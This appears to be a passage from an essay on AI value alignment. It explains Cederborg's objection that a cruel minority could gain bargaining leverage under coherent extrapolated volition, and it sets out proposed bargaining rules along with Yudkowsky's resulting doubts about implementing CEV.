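In the earlier example, 1% of people would choose a hell worth −100 for everyone else, and the rest would choose a future worth +1. For someone in the majority, the draw is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, slightly less than a future worth 0. The table shows how this changes with the size of the cruel minority.

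| Share who would choose hell | Expected value of the draw for everyone else | What everyone else would give up to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.90 | About a tenth of their good future |
| 0.5% | +0.50 | About half |
| 1% | −0.01 | All of it |
| 2% | −1.02 | All of it, and they would accept some suffering too |

A worse hell gives the minority more power. If superintelligence could create one worth −1,000,000, a 1% chance of it would make the draw worth about −10,000, and the majority would accept a punishment worth −9,000 to avoid the draw. With a hell that bad, about one person in a million, or roughly 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, would be enough to cancel out the majority's good future.

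Any safe bargaining rule must therefore ensure that nobody gets a better deal by being more willing to hurt others. Majority voting would remove the draw, but Cederborg points out that even a narrow majority could then do anything it liked to everyone else. Alternatively, if talks fail, everyone could keep an equal share of resources, with nobody allowed to use theirs against anyone else. The 99% could then expect about +0.99 without any deal, and the cruel minority would have only its own 1% to bargain with.

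Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any wish about another person unless the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the AI taking it into account. The majority's delegates would then have no reason to fear hell. The rule needs a careful definition of concern, because Shoko Asahara taught that killing people could save them from bad karma, and his followers might have described murder as concern for the victim. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults, so someone could still ask it to create new minds and make them suffer.

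One commenter on Cederborg's post asked why the designers should not exclude fanatics, but noted that the more people or values a designer rules out in advance, the harder it is to get everyone to accept the plan. Cederborg's rule partly avoids this problem by applying to everyone, but people who believe that heretics deserve hell would still see it as taking sides.

Yudkowsky concluded from Cederborg's objection that people who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, are not clever enough to implement CEV. He now thinks people of ordinary intelligence probably should not try, even with a long time to think. If he is right, enhanced people would have to write the rules for combining everyone's wishes. Until they finished, unenhanced people would have to depend on pauses, divided authority and vetoes for protection.
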